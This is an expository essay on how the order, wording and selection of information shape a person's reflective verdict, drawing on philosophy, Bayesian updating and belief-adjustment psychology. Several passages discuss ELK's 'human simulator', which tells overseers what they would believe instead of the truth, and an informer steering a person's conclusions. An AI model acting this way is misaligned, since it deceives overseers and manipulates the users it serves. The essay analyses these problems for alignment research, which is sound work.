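# Path Dependence and Manipulability of a Person's Reflective Verdict

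## What is a reflective verdict, and why would anyone rely on one?

A person's reflective verdict on a question is what that person would conclude after receiving extensive information and instruction and thinking at length. Philosophers have used the idea to explain what it means for something to be good or just. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want to use it to decide what a powerful system should do when the people it serves cannot yet judge the matter themselves. Both uses require that enough information and thought would bring a given person to some definite conclusion. But the conclusion can depend on what the person learns, the order in which they learn it, and how it is worded. Anyone else who chooses the content, order and wording may therefore also be choosing the conclusion.

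Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, imagine an AI system that predicts influenza using a model that includes viruses, while its human overseers attribute flu to miasma, the bad air that many doctors blamed for epidemics before germ theory. Suppose ten guests at a party fall ill, and an overseer who can explain such a cluster only by miasma asks whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues would like the system to answer yes, because something real causes these clusters and "miasma" is the overseer's word for it. If a bioterrorist had poisoned everyone on the guest list, they would like the system to answer no, because the poisoning matched the usual pattern only by coincidence. They admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and they regard clarifying them as a job for philosophy rather than machine learning.

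In their example the system only translates and teaches the asker nothing. Going beyond their report, suppose the system first teaches the asker, then answers with whatever the asker concludes. Ten guests at a party have caught flu, and the asker wants to know whether miasma was present. The system could teach the asker in either of two ways, neither of which includes anything false. In one, the asker learns that when doctors spoke of miasma they were responding to whatever makes people at a gathering fall ill together, which is germs passing from guest to guest. The asker concludes that miasma was present. In the other, the asker learns that foul vapours do not cause flu, that scientists refuted the miasma theory, and that germs made these guests ill. The asker concludes that there was no miasma at the party or anywhere else.

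Whether one of these two askers has simply made a mistake about a word depends on how words for kinds of things get their reference. On a descriptivist theory, a word picks out whatever fits the description that competent speakers associate with it. Nothing fits the description of miasma, so the word refers to nothing and the second asker is right. On a causal-historical theory, a word picks out the kind of thing that people were in contact with when they introduced it, however wrong their beliefs about it, and the first asker has a good case. The second asker needs to assume some descriptivist theory, and so do eliminativists, who hold that beliefs and desires do not exist because the everyday psychology that posits them is false. Mallon, Machery and colleagues, crediting William Lycan, note that the falsity of a theory implies the nonexistence of what it posits only on some descriptivist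 theory of reference.

Experiments on ordinary speakers have not settled which theory is correct. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016), in *Ambiguous Reference*, argue from their own studies that natural kind terms take a descriptivist reading in some conversational settings and a causal-historical one in others. If so, each course of instruction may create the reading that makes its asker right. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, worked with a case close to miasma. Their participants read that medieval researchers had described a scaly animal with poisonous breath, the "catoblepas", and that historians had since traced the description to badly observed wildebeests. Devitt and Porter had the participants produce their own sentences with the word, hoping to vindicate the causal-historical theory. Instead they found elements of both theories, and participants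 who contradicted one another and themselves. They blame the test, arguing that people cannot be competent with a word they have only just met. That explanation is weaker for someone who has talked of miasma all their life. *Fake gnus!* (2021) rejects the theory that such terms are ambiguous, arguing that the experiments do not support it and that the standard arguments against descriptivism count equally against it. If that is right, the second asker has probably gone from true premises to a false conclusion, though the two courses of instruction would still have produced two verdicts.

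The same split occurs over words that matter more to people. Many philosophers think that ordinary beliefs about free will are deeply mistaken. Some conclude that free will does not exist, while others conclude that it exists but people have been wrong about what it is like. *Free will eliminativism* reports Nichols's view that "free will exists" is false in some contexts and true in others. The paper grants his account of reference for the sake of argument but still prefers to say that free will does not exist.

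### Who relies on reflective verdicts

Ideal-observer theories of ethics treat a moral claim as a claim about what a hypothetical judge would approve of. Roderick Firth worked out the best-known modern version in 1952. His observer knows every nonmoral fact, can picture all of them vividly, has no stake or passions in the matter, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because including them would make the definition circular. In Richard Brandt's 1959 formula, "x is better than y" means that anyone who was fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial, calm and otherwise normal would prefer x to y. These theories are appealing because they allow moral claims to be true or false without moral facts beyond facts about how minds respond, and because they explain why ignorance and bias spoil a moral judgement. But the word "anyone"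 assumes that all such people would prefer the same thing. Related theories replace the judge with the person's own fully informed self, and critics have raised serious doubts about whether any such self exists. A real person could only approach the knowledge of Firth's observer by learning one fact after another.

Reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's general principles and particular judgements agree after mutual adjustment. Nelson Goodman introduced the method to justify rules of inductive logic, and John Rawls named and popularized it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Suppose a man believes that one must obey every command in the Bible and that it is wrong to stone anybody for witchcraft. He can limit the principle to the Ten Commandments, let a gentler passage override the harsh one, or decide that the stoning was right. Each change would bring him closer to equilibrium,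 but they would leave him with very different beliefs. Rawls thought that the end state describes principles already underlying people's sense of justice, which suggests that those principles are there to be found. Kai Nielsen, who defended the method, disagreed and held that people construct the pattern by using the method rather than discover it. Paul Thagard, who attacked the method, warned that it can settle on norms that are stable but worse than others. In the wide version, which Norman Daniels did much to develop, people also take their scientific and philosophical background theories into account, so the outcome also depends on what they have learned.

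In AI, the reliance on reflective verdicts arises because a system can represent things that its users do not know how to ask about. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the SmartVault, an imaginary building in which an AI system protects a diamond through actions too complicated for the owner to follow. The owner sees only a camera picture, so a thief who tampers with the camera can make the diamond look safe. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the system to report what its own predictions already depend on, for instance that the diamond is gone. Training might produce a "direct translator", which maps the system's internal variables onto the owner's concepts and reports the theft, or a "human simulator", which outputs what the owner would believe on seeing the video and reports a safe diamond. Both give correct answers on the easy cases for which humans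 can supply training data, so the data alone do not favour the translator. The human's own conclusion is the wrong output for a question like where the diamond is. But direct translation works only when humans already have the relevant concepts, and some questions, such as their example of whether an alien form of life has moral value, may depend on concepts that no human has yet. For such questions, Christiano and colleagues propose that the system go by what people will think once they have grown wiser, through a chain in which each person delegates to later and better-informed ones.

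Christiano and colleagues make a modest case for trusting those later people, and it is the best general argument for relying on reflective verdicts. Everyone already makes choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and anyone who hopes to reach good conclusions eventually is trusting that process. Future people will also have whatever tools have been built by then. If those later people cannot work out the answer, Christiano and colleagues see little hope that anybody could. The alternative is to act on what people happen to think now. This is a good reason to prefer a person's later judgement to their present one, though it leaves open whether there is only one later judgement to prefer.

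### Verdicts, paths and ranges

A little notation makes that question precise. Fix a question and a person h. A path p is the whole sequence of information, wording, instruction and reflection by which h reaches a verdict, and V(h, p) is the verdict that h reaches on it. Let A be the set of admissible paths, meaning those that a given account counts as proper ways of informing someone, for example the ones without lies, threats or drugs. The range is the set of verdicts that h would reach on the paths in A:

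R(h, A) = { V(h, p) : p is in A }

The verdict is well defined relative to A if the range has exactly one member, and path-dependent if it has more than one. If A contains only the two courses of instruction about miasma, the range is {yes, no}. If A also includes a course that explains both theories of reference, the asker might reply that the question has no answer, which would give the range a third member.

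The range R(h, A) depends on A, the set of admissible paths. If a larger set B includes all of A, then R(h, B) includes all of R(h, A), because extra paths can add verdicts but never remove one. An account can therefore always reach a well-defined verdict by admitting fewer paths, down to a single one. Someone who admits only the second course about miasma gets a definite "no". Proponents of such an account need a reason for their choice of A other than liking the result. The range also depends on h, so two people may each have a range with one member and still disagree.

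The notation simplifies in two ways. It assumes that every path ends, whereas a person might keep changing their mind for as long as anyone kept talking to them. It also suits yes-or-no verdicts better than degrees of confidence. If a verdict is a probability, almost any range will contain many numbers, and the useful questions are how far apart they are and whether the difference would change a decision. For someone who will act on any probability above 0.5, a range from 0.62 to 0.71 leads to the same decision throughout, while a range from 0.4 to 0.7 includes numbers on both sides of the threshold.

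### Order, wording and selection

Paths can differ in the order of their items, in how the items are worded, and in which items they include. For example, an asker might get both lessons about miasma. If the asker first learns that miasma was germs, the refutation may then sound like a correction of detail, that doctors were wrong about the vapours. If the refutation comes first, the asker may think of germs as what replaced miasma. A difference in the final answers that is due only to the order of the lessons is an order effect.

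A framing effect is a difference in judgment that comes from describing the same facts in different words. "Doctors were wrong about what miasma was" and "doctors were wrong to think there was miasma" could both describe the same discovery. Devitt and Porter note that minor changes to a prompt have often altered what people take a term to refer to. The setting of a question can have a similar effect. Tobia, Newman and Knobe found that people use two sets of criteria to sort things into natural kinds, and give more weight to surface features in legal contexts and to deep structure in scientific ones. The same person might therefore give a coroner and a biologist different answers about the same case.

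Selection is the choice of which true items a person sees. To measure any one of these influences, an experimenter has to hold the other two fixed. Actual teaching seldom separates them. The two courses about miasma, for example, differ in both selection and wording.

### Path-dependent and steerable

A person's reflective verdict is path-dependent when different admissible paths would lead that person to different verdicts. Manipulation also requires an informer, meaning another person, an institution or an AI system that chooses the path. A verdict is steerable when an informer can predict which available path leads to which verdict, and so choose between the verdicts. Every steerable verdict is path-dependent, but many path-dependent verdicts are not steerable, because nobody can make that prediction.

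Christiano and colleagues describe a brilliant marketer whose only aim is to increase the number of paperclips. The marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement for one viewer, who five years later decides that paperclips are wonderful and sets about making them. Looking back over those five years, the viewer finds nothing wrong. But after almost all of the many other advertisements they could have watched, the viewer would have thought the paperclip future a bad one. Christiano and colleagues note that such manipulation is rare by default because it requires someone to select actions very carefully. If the viewer had seen the same advertisement by chance, their opinion would be just as odd and just as path-dependent, but nobody would have manipulated them into it.

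Path dependence and steerability also undermine a verdict in different ways. Path dependence by itself makes the verdict partly a matter of luck, so a theory that defines the good by that verdict makes the good partly a matter of luck too. Steerability lets the verdict reflect what the informer wanted. A person's verdict can become more steerable without any change in the person, because steerability depends on how well the informer predicts their response. A village doctor with two pamphlets on miasma may have no idea which will produce a "yes", while a system with a good model of the asker might be able to predict it before the conversation starts.

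An informer can't avoid shaping the asker's verdict by telling them everything. Nobody can take in everything, and lack of time is not the only reason. In another SmartVault example from Christiano and colleagues, the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a human could think of. An operator who wants to fool the camera thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer with the same general understanding of the world watches the video, happens to think of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with anything. The observer reached the wrong verdict because of which weaknesses came to mind, even though no informer chose them.

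Reviewing a hundred considerations is much harder when they bear on one another, because the combinations matter too. There are 161,700 ways to choose three items from a hundred, and spending a minute on each combination would take about 337 eight-hour days. A hundred items have more than 10^30 possible subsets. Christiano and colleagues say that the space of possible considerations is in general exponentially large. In their example, a person writes some text and encrypts it, and an identical person shown only the encrypted text would need exponentially long to work out the original.

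Any finite course of instruction leaves out nearly everything, and someone or something determines what stays in. An informer can let the asker choose, but the asker will then start from whatever is available, such as a school textbook or the first page of search results. Other people helped make that selection too. Christiano and colleagues refuse to assume that the situation a person would have been in without asking is a safe baseline, because a sophisticated adversary may already have arranged it.

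## Would a perfectly rational learner reach the same verdict in any order?

An informer who has chosen which items to include still has to put them in order. Suppose two askers receive the same true items, one in the reverse of the other's order, and neither makes a mistake in reasoning. According to the standard theory of rational belief, they end up with the same opinion. The proof is short, but its assumptions tend to fail during extended instruction.

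The theory's rule for learning is conditionalization. When a learner becomes certain of a fact E, the new probability of any hypothesis H is the old probability of H given E, written P(H | E). In terms of odds, the learner multiplies the old odds on H by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of E if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. Weisberg, in *Commutativity or Holism?*, imagines someone who finds a murder weapon in the maid's room and also hears testimony about her alibi. Suppose the investigator starts at even odds on her guilt, the weapon is four times as probable if she is guilty as if she is innocent, and the testimony is half as probable if she is guilty as if she is innocent. With the weapon first, the odds go from 1 to 4 to 2. With the testimony first, they go from 1 to 1/2 to 2. Either way the investigator ends at 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds.

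The order of the evidence doesn't change the learner's final probability, even if the items aren't independent. After learning E and then F, the learner's probability for H is P(H | E and F), and "E and F" is the same proposition as "F and E". If two newspapers carry the same story because one copied the other, whichever the learner reads first might multiply the odds of H by 4, and the other by about 1.

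Sometimes the order is itself evidence. As Weisberg notes, a traffic light that looks red and then green supports a different conclusion about the junction than one that looks green and then red. Two observers who see opposite sequences have learned different things, so they may properly disagree. The result also doesn't limit what an informer can do by selecting evidence. An informer who omits the alibi leaves the investigator at odds of 4 to 1, and the theory of Bayesian persuasion covers how far such choices can move a perfect reasoner.

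The result assumes that the learner becomes certain of each item, has a single probability for each hypothesis, knows what each item means, remembers everything relevant, and had every hypothesis in mind from the start.

### Evidence that is less than certain

A glance at a jellybean in dim light can make someone more confident that it is red without making them certain. Richard Jeffrey's rule of 1965 covers such cases. If an experience directly changes the probabilities of some exclusive possibilities E1, E2 and so on, the learner sets

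Pnew(H) = P(H | E1) × Pnew(E1) + P(H | E2) × Pnew(E2) + ...

and every other belief adjusts to match. Suppose the probability of "red" starts at 0.5, moves to 0.8 after one glance and moves to 0.6 after another. It ends at 0.6. With the two values in the reverse order it ends at 0.8. Whichever value comes last overwrites the other, and many philosophers have counted this against Jeffrey's rule.

According to Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, Rudolf Carnap pointed out the problem with this comparison in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. The value 0.6 reflects both the second glance and everything the learner already believed, including what the first glance taught them. *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?* (Lange 2000) defends the rule on similar grounds. Reversing the numbers does not reverse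 the experiences. If a learner's probability for red goes from 0.1 to 0.8 and then to 0.9, both glances favoured red, but if it goes from 0.1 to 0.9 and then to 0.8, the first glance was very clear and the second counted against red.

Hartry Field showed in 1978 how to isolate what an experience contributes by itself, as the ratio of the new odds to the old. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the odds by 4. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 takes the odds from 4 to 1.5, a multiplier of 0.375. If the learner applies the multipliers in the reverse order, the probability goes from 0.5 to about 0.27 and then to 0.6, the same as before. Wagner also proved a converse, that under mild conditions two Jeffrey updates give the same result in either order only if each has the same multiplier in both orders.

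Daniel Garber objected that, if the multiplier is a property of the stimulus, looking repeatedly at the same bean in the same light would drive the probability towards 1. Five glances with a multiplier of 4 would turn even odds into 1,024 to 1. Wagner answers that Field's analysis holds without that physical interpretation. If the multiplier measures what the learner learns, a fifth identical glance should get a multiplier close to 1. Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, objects instead that Lange's defence makes the inputs to Jeffrey's rule defective in a way that ordinary evidence is not. That is a reason to doubt the rule, but it is no reason for a rational learner to give the last glance extra weight.

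A learner faces the same choice on hearing how confident someone else is. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) associates Jeffrey with treating the stated confidence as a correction to one's present view, and Judea Pearl with treating it as evidence to combine with that view. Suppose a learner at 0.5 hears 0.8 from one adviser and 0.6 from another. If each figure is a correction, the learner ends up agreeing with whoever spoke last. If each is evidence, the odds go up by a factor of 4 and a factor of 1.5, and the learner ends at about 0.86 in either order. So whether order matters depends on what the learner takes the figures to mean. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) warns that when two inputs are incompatible, Jeffrey's rule discards the earlier one, while a likelihood-based method gives the pair a probability of zero, which may alert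 the learner that their model is wrong.

Weisberg found a harder problem. A learner sees what looks like a red jellybean, raises her confidence that it is red from 0.1 to 0.9, and then notices that the lamps are tinted red. Her confidence should return to 0.1. If she had noticed the lamps first, it should have stayed at 0.1 when she saw the bean. Jeffrey's rule, applied to the bean's colour, cannot make both orders end at 0.1. Before she looked, the tint of the lamps had no bearing on the colour of the bean, and the rule preserves that independence, so discovering the tint afterwards leaves her at 0.9. Requiring that the order make no difference makes things worse, because the glance must then multiply the odds of red by 81 even for someone who already knows about the lamps.

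The obvious repair is to conditionalize on "the bean looks red", having worked out beforehand how beans look under tinted lamps, so that both orders give the right answer. Weisberg replies that something could undermine that proposition too, such as a call from a neurology laboratory reporting that the learner is a poor judge of their own colour experiences. He concludes that rules of this family cannot leave every belief open to undermining. This matters in practice for anyone taking a course of instruction. If they have never considered how a source might mislead them, these rules give them no proper way to discount it afterwards, though they could have done so easily if the warning had come first.

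### Several probabilities at once

Some learners have no single probability to start from, for example because they have consulted several experts who disagree and have no basis for weighting them. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach 2015) studies a learner who starts with a set of probability assignments and uses each new fact to decide which to keep. The learner keeps an assignment if the fact's probability under it is at least some fraction of the highest probability under any assignment in the set, then conditionalizes the remaining assignments on the fact.

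One of Kovach's examples can be told as a case with four suspects. The first expert gives each suspect a 1/4 probability of guilt. The second gives the maid 1/4, the butler 1/8, the cook 1/2 and the gardener 1/8. The learner considers these two views and every mixture of them, and keeps only whichever best predicted the news. Suppose the learner first hears that the gardener is innocent. The second expert gave this a probability of 7/8 and the first gave it 3/4, so the learner keeps the second expert's view. When the cook is also cleared, the maid's probability of guilt becomes 2/3. If the news about the cook comes first, the learner keeps the first expert's view, because the first expert gave the cook's innocence a probability of 3/4 and the second gave it only 1/2. After the gardener is cleared, the maid's probability of guilt is then 1/2.

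This is a primacy effect. The earliest item has extra weight because it determines which expert the learner listens to from then on. Kovach shows that the only version of the rule sure to avoid this effect is the one that never drops an expert. In the example, that version leaves the maid's probability somewhere between 1/2 and 2/3 in either order, and the learner never finds out which expert predicts better.

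A learner who remembers the original experts can also avoid the primacy effect by choosing whichever expert gave the highest probability to both facts together. The first expert gave them 1/2 and the second 3/8, so the learner follows the first and gives the maid probability 1/2, whichever fact came first. A learner who instead weights the experts equally is a normal Bayesian and ends at 4/7 in either order. The primacy effect therefore comes from permanently dismissing an expert after seeing only part of the evidence.

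### Evidence that needs interpreting

Conditionalization is a rule for updating on a piece of evidence once the learner knows what it is. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag 1999) models a learner who sometimes misidentifies the evidence. The learner starts at even odds between two hypotheses and receives a series of independent signals. Whenever a signal goes against the hypothesis the learner currently favours, there is some chance that the learner misreads it as support. The learner is unaware of this and otherwise updates perfectly. If misreading is common enough, or the individual signals are weak enough, the learner may become nearly certain of the false hypothesis after infinitely many signals. If the bias is severe and the signals seemed to the learner almost evenly split, an observer who knows about the bias and the learner's confidence may reasonably bet on the other hypothesis.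 This happens only when the learner has fairly weak evidence for the favoured hypothesis, so the learner's best guess is still right most of the time.

Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, explain why somebody might misread evidence in this way. In their model, unclear signals are equally common whichever hypothesis is true, so a learner who remembered them accurately would ignore them. Their learner instead interprets each unclear signal according to current belief and remembers only that interpretation. Suppose each signal doubles or halves the odds, and a learner at even odds receives "for, unclear, unclear, against". The odds go to 2, then to 4 and 8 as the learner reads both unclear signals as "for", and then back to 4, a probability of 0.8. In the mirror order, "against, unclear, unclear, for", the odds go to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and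 then 1/4, a probability of 0.2. A learner who ignored the unclear signals would correctly end at 0.5 in both cases.

Fryer and colleagues give an example in which two learners with different starting points see the same sequence of signals: three for a hypothesis, one against it and three unclear. The learner who starts with a probability of 3/4 that the hypothesis is true ends at 96/97, and the one who starts at 1/4 ends at 1/7. If both had ignored the unclear signals, the second learner would have ended at 4/7 and agreed with the first that the hypothesis is probably true.

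Interpreting unclear signals according to one's current belief is close to the best policy for someone who has to act on each signal as it arrives. The error is in later treating that guess as evidence. Fryer and colleagues also show that patient learners can come close to the result of perfect memory if they initially interpret some unclear signals at random. In their online experiment, more than 600 people read research summaries on climate change and the death penalty. People at opposite extremes of prior belief differed by 0.8 standard deviations in how they interpreted the summaries, and more than half moved further from the average belief on at least one topic. This supports the model's account of interpretation, but Fryer and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not refute Bayesian updating, since the participants might have had richer background beliefs that made their interpretations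 reasonable.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) drops the Bayesian axiom that expresses complete trust in the information received, and a form of confirmation bias follows.

Rabin and Schrag distinguish misreading evidence from no longer looking at it. They describe an experiment in which Bruner and Potter showed about 90 people blurred pictures that gradually came into focus, stopping at the same sharpness for everyone. Fewer than a quarter of those who began with the most severe blur identified the pictures, compared with more than half of those who began with a light blur. Early guesses evidently interfered with recognition. But if examining evidence takes effort, it can be rational to stop once one is confident enough, and where a learner stops will depend on what they happened to see first.

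The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that predictable changes of mind can be fully rational. Ordinarily, a Bayesian's present probability for a claim must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later, so they can't predict which way it will move. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, which disputes his argument, describes someone who is about to become either a Republican or a Democrat and knows that Republicans believe two particular claims and Democrats reject both. He can therefore expect to grow more confident that the claims are either both true or both false. Dorst thinks this can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is reasonable to be unsure what it supports. If Dorst is right, a learner who knew their path in advance could sometimes predict how it would change their mind and still have no reason to correct for it.

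### Limited memory

Nobody remembers every item in a long course of instruction. Wilson's *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014) works out the best policy for a Bayesian whose memory has a fixed number of possible states and who must choose an action at an unpredictable time. This policy reproduces several apparent biases, including confirmation bias and the tendency of people's beliefs to diverge after they see the same evidence.

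A toy model with five memory states shows how limited memory makes order matter. The states run from −2, strongly against, to +2, strongly for. The learner starts at 0, moves up one state for each item in favour and down one for each item against, and cannot go past the ends. Three items for and then two against take the learner to +2, where the third item has no effect, and then down to 0. Two against and then three for take the learner to −2 and then up to +1. The later items have more influence, which is a recency effect. But the best policies that Fryer and colleagues attribute to Wilson and to earlier work by Hellman and Cover make the extreme states hard to leave. Under those policies, the learner probably stays at whichever extreme it reaches first, which is a primacy effect. Whether limited memory favours early or late items thus depends on the policy. In Wilson's model, two learners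 who hear the items in different orders can disagree for a long time, but not permanently.

### Hypotheses the learner never had

Every case so far has assumed that the learner has already thought of the hypotheses. Someone who has never heard of germs has no probability for "germs made these guests ill", and conditionalization cannot supply one, because P(H | E) is defined only for an H the learner has already thought of. Much extended instruction introduces new concepts, so this gap is serious for reflective verdicts.

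The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this situation in 2013, known as reverse Bayesianism. When a learner becomes aware of new possibilities, the old ones keep their relative probabilities. *Unforeseen Evidence* gives the condition for any two events E and F that the learner already had in mind:

Pnew(E) / Pnew(F) = Pold(E) / Pold(F)

If miasma was twice as probable as poisoned food before the learner heard of germs, under this rule it is still twice as probable afterwards. The rule does not determine how much probability goes to germs, so a tenth and nine tenths both satisfy it.

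That freedom is enough to make order matter. Suppose an asker gives miasma a probability of 2/3 and poisoned food 1/3. One lesson introduces germs, and the asker gives them half of the total probability. The other lesson is that one guest arrived ill and those sitting nearest fell ill first. Suppose this evidence has a probability of 0.8 if germs were responsible, 0.2 if miasma was and 0.1 if the food was. If the asker learns about germs first and then conditionalizes on the evidence, germs end up with a probability of about 0.83. If the evidence comes first, miasma becomes four times as probable as poisoned food, and germs are then added at 0.5. Miasma ends up four times as probable as the food in both orders, as reverse Bayesianism requires, but the probability of germs differs.

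The asker could notice that evidence they already have supports the new hypothesis and give it a probability above one half. That is reasonable, but conditionalization does not explain it, because the asker is already certain of the evidence and cannot learn it again. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) extends reverse Bayesianism to cases where the learner discovers a possibility and learns a fact in one step, and describes a variant by Karni and co-authors that preserves ratios only among old events that remain possible. A learner can also reserve some probability in advance for whatever they have not yet thought of, though how much is still up to them. According to *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), the 2013 rule left out expectations about future discoveries, and later work by Karni and Vierø added them.

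The two readings of "miasma" matter here too, because evidence for germs is evidence for miasma if germs are what miasma was all along, but makes miasma less probable if germs are a rival explanation. *Unforeseen Evidence* treats both cases formally, the first as dividing an old possibility and the second as adding a new one. Which case applies depends on what the word meant, and two askers could disagree about that while following every rule in this section.

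### Which order effects are errors

One way to sort these cases is to show the learner the full record, with both orders and both results, and see whether their own standards favor one answer. They do when a later glance has overwritten an earlier one, when the learner has stored a guess as evidence, or when one early fact has led them to dismiss an expert for good. In each case, some calculation on the total evidence gives the same answer in any order, and a learner who sees it has reason to switch to it. These effects are errors, even when they come from sensible shortcuts. Limited memory and attention are not the learner's mistakes, but written notes and more time reduce their effects, so a careful teaching procedure could remove much of the order dependence they cause.

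With new concepts, the order can matter. The asker who reached 0.83 on one path and 0.5 on the other can, once they see both results, make them agree by deciding what probability germs should have had before any evidence. But the theory doesn't fix that probability, and another asker could rationally choose a different one. On factual questions, this difference often matters little once more evidence arrives. Two more pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds on germs by ten would bring both paths to at least 0.99. Similar evidence is unlikely to be available on whether an alien form of life has moral value, and none could settle what "miasma" meant, since both askers may already agree on all the facts about germs. On such questions, the same person could reach different verdicts depending on the order of teaching, without making a mistake on either path.

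## How much do order and wording change what people conclude?

Solomon Asch (1946) found that people think better of a stranger described as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious than of one described by the same six words in reverse order. Asch's participants gave the early words more weight, but later experimenters often found that the last items counted most. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, proposed a single model to explain when each happens.

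### The belief-adjustment model

In the model, a person's belief has a strength S between 0 and 1, and the person adjusts it after each new item:

Snew = Sold + w × (s − R)

Here s is how strong the person takes the item to be, R is the reference point they judge it against, and w is the weight they give to the adjustment. If they treat the item as counting for or against the claim, s runs from −1 to +1 and R is 0. If they treat it as an estimate of where their belief should be, like a forecaster's figure, s runs from 0 to 1 and R is their current belief, so they move towards the estimate.

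The weight depends on the belief itself:

w = α × Sold, for an item that lowers the belief
w = β × (1 − Sold), for an item that raises it

The numbers α and β, each between 0 and 1, measure the person's sensitivity to unfavourable and favourable items respectively. The stronger the current belief, the more an unfavourable item lowers it and the less a favourable item raises it (Ibrahim and Shehata 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*). Hogarth and Einhorn called this pattern a contrast effect.

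Suppose someone's belief starts at 0.5 with full sensitivity (α = β = 1), and they meet one item of strength +0.5 and one of strength −0.5. If the favourable item comes first, the belief rises by 0.5 × 0.5 to 0.75, then falls by 0.75 × 0.5 to 0.375. If the unfavourable item comes first, the belief falls to 0.25, then rises by 0.75 × 0.5 to 0.625. In both orders the belief ends on the later item's side of 0.5, which is a recency effect. A Bayesian who had gone from 0.5 to 0.75 would return to 0.5 after equally strong opposing evidence. The person in the model overshoots because each change is scaled by the distance left to move, which is 0.75 for the fall but was only 0.5 for the rise.

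For two opposed items, the gap between the two orders is α × β times the product of their strengths, whatever the starting belief. That is 0.25 in the example, but only 0.01 if each item has a strength of 0.1. If both items favour the claim, there is no gap, because each one closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 1. With estimates, order can matter even when both are above the starting belief. Someone at 0.5 who hears 0.9 and then 0.6 ends at 0.63, while someone who hears 0.6 and then 0.9 ends at about 0.71. This resembles the learner who treats another person's stated confidence as a correction and so ends up close to whoever spoke last.

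So far the person has given a judgement after every item, which psychologists call step-by-step judgement. In end-of-sequence judgement, the person hears everything and answers once. Hogarth and Einhorn supposed that on a short, simple task such a person uses the first item as an anchor and makes a single adjustment for the rest. The adjustment is usually too small, which produces a primacy effect. If the material is complicated, holding it all in mind takes too much effort, so people revise as they go without being asked, and the recency effect returns.

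In a long series, which Hogarth and Einhorn took to mean about seventeen items or more, people grow less responsive to each new item. The example shows what that can do. If sensitivity to the second item is only half of what it was for the first, the favourable item followed by the unfavourable one leads to about 0.56, and the reverse order to about 0.44. Now the earlier item wins. The crossover comes when sensitivity has dropped to two thirds, and at that point the two orders agree. The predictions for mixed evidence are:

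| Series | Judgement after each item | One judgement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |

### How the predictions have fared

The model's best-supported prediction is recency, meaning that people who judge mixed evidence step by step give more weight to the latest items. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports this effect in both between-subjects and within-subjects experiments. The effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the product of strengths implies, and it persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) tested practice instead. Participants classified planes as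 hostile or commercial from their route and ID, and learned how reliable these clues were from feedback over many trials. Their beliefs still depended on which clue came first, mostly in the way the model predicts.

Researchers have tested order effects on accountants often enough for a review, *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005). *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) attributes this interest to the way auditors work, collecting and evaluating evidence in sequence and updating their beliefs as they go. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that order affected experienced tax professionals' judgments of ambiguous tax treatments, but the client's wishes did not. Inexperienced professionals were swayed by the client's wishes but not by order. In *Time for an Update*, Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz (2024) showed psychology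 novices a series of invented study results for each of several invented hypotheses. Participants often gave the latest result the most weight.

Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions have done less well when people judge only at the end. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor convicted of murdering her two baby sons and later cleared on appeal. Participants read four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, with either the prosecution's or the defence's set first. Those who judged after every item gave more guilty verdicts when the prosecution came last, and put the probability of guilt at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.48 when the defence came last. Those who judged only after each complete set showed no reliable order effect, though Hogarth and Einhorn expected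 recency in tasks this complex.

Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who see a whole set of evidence at once build a story from it, and that a coherent story does not much depend on which part came first. But even this group gave one judgement halfway through, so they were not judging only at the end. In a second study, 93 participants judged the first side's evidence item by item and the second side's all at once. The average was 60.7% when the prosecution came last and 55.4% when the defence did, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few people, the result is compatible with anything from a small effect in the other direction to a recency effect of about 15 points.

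The same participants also estimated how probable each item of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. Those who judged step by step changed their beliefs by roughly as much as Bayes' rule required given their own estimates, yet the two orders left them 19 points apart. Most of that gap must therefore have come from how strong each item seemed when they reached it, or from their first judgement, which Qiao and Lagnado could not check because there was no earlier belief to compare it with. Fryer and colleagues' account of unclear signals suggests a similar result, although their learner shows primacy rather than recency.

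Among other legal studies, Qiao and Lagnado list several that found primacy and a larger number that found recency. This matters in court because the defence may speak last in English criminal trials, while the government gives the final rebuttal in American federal trials.

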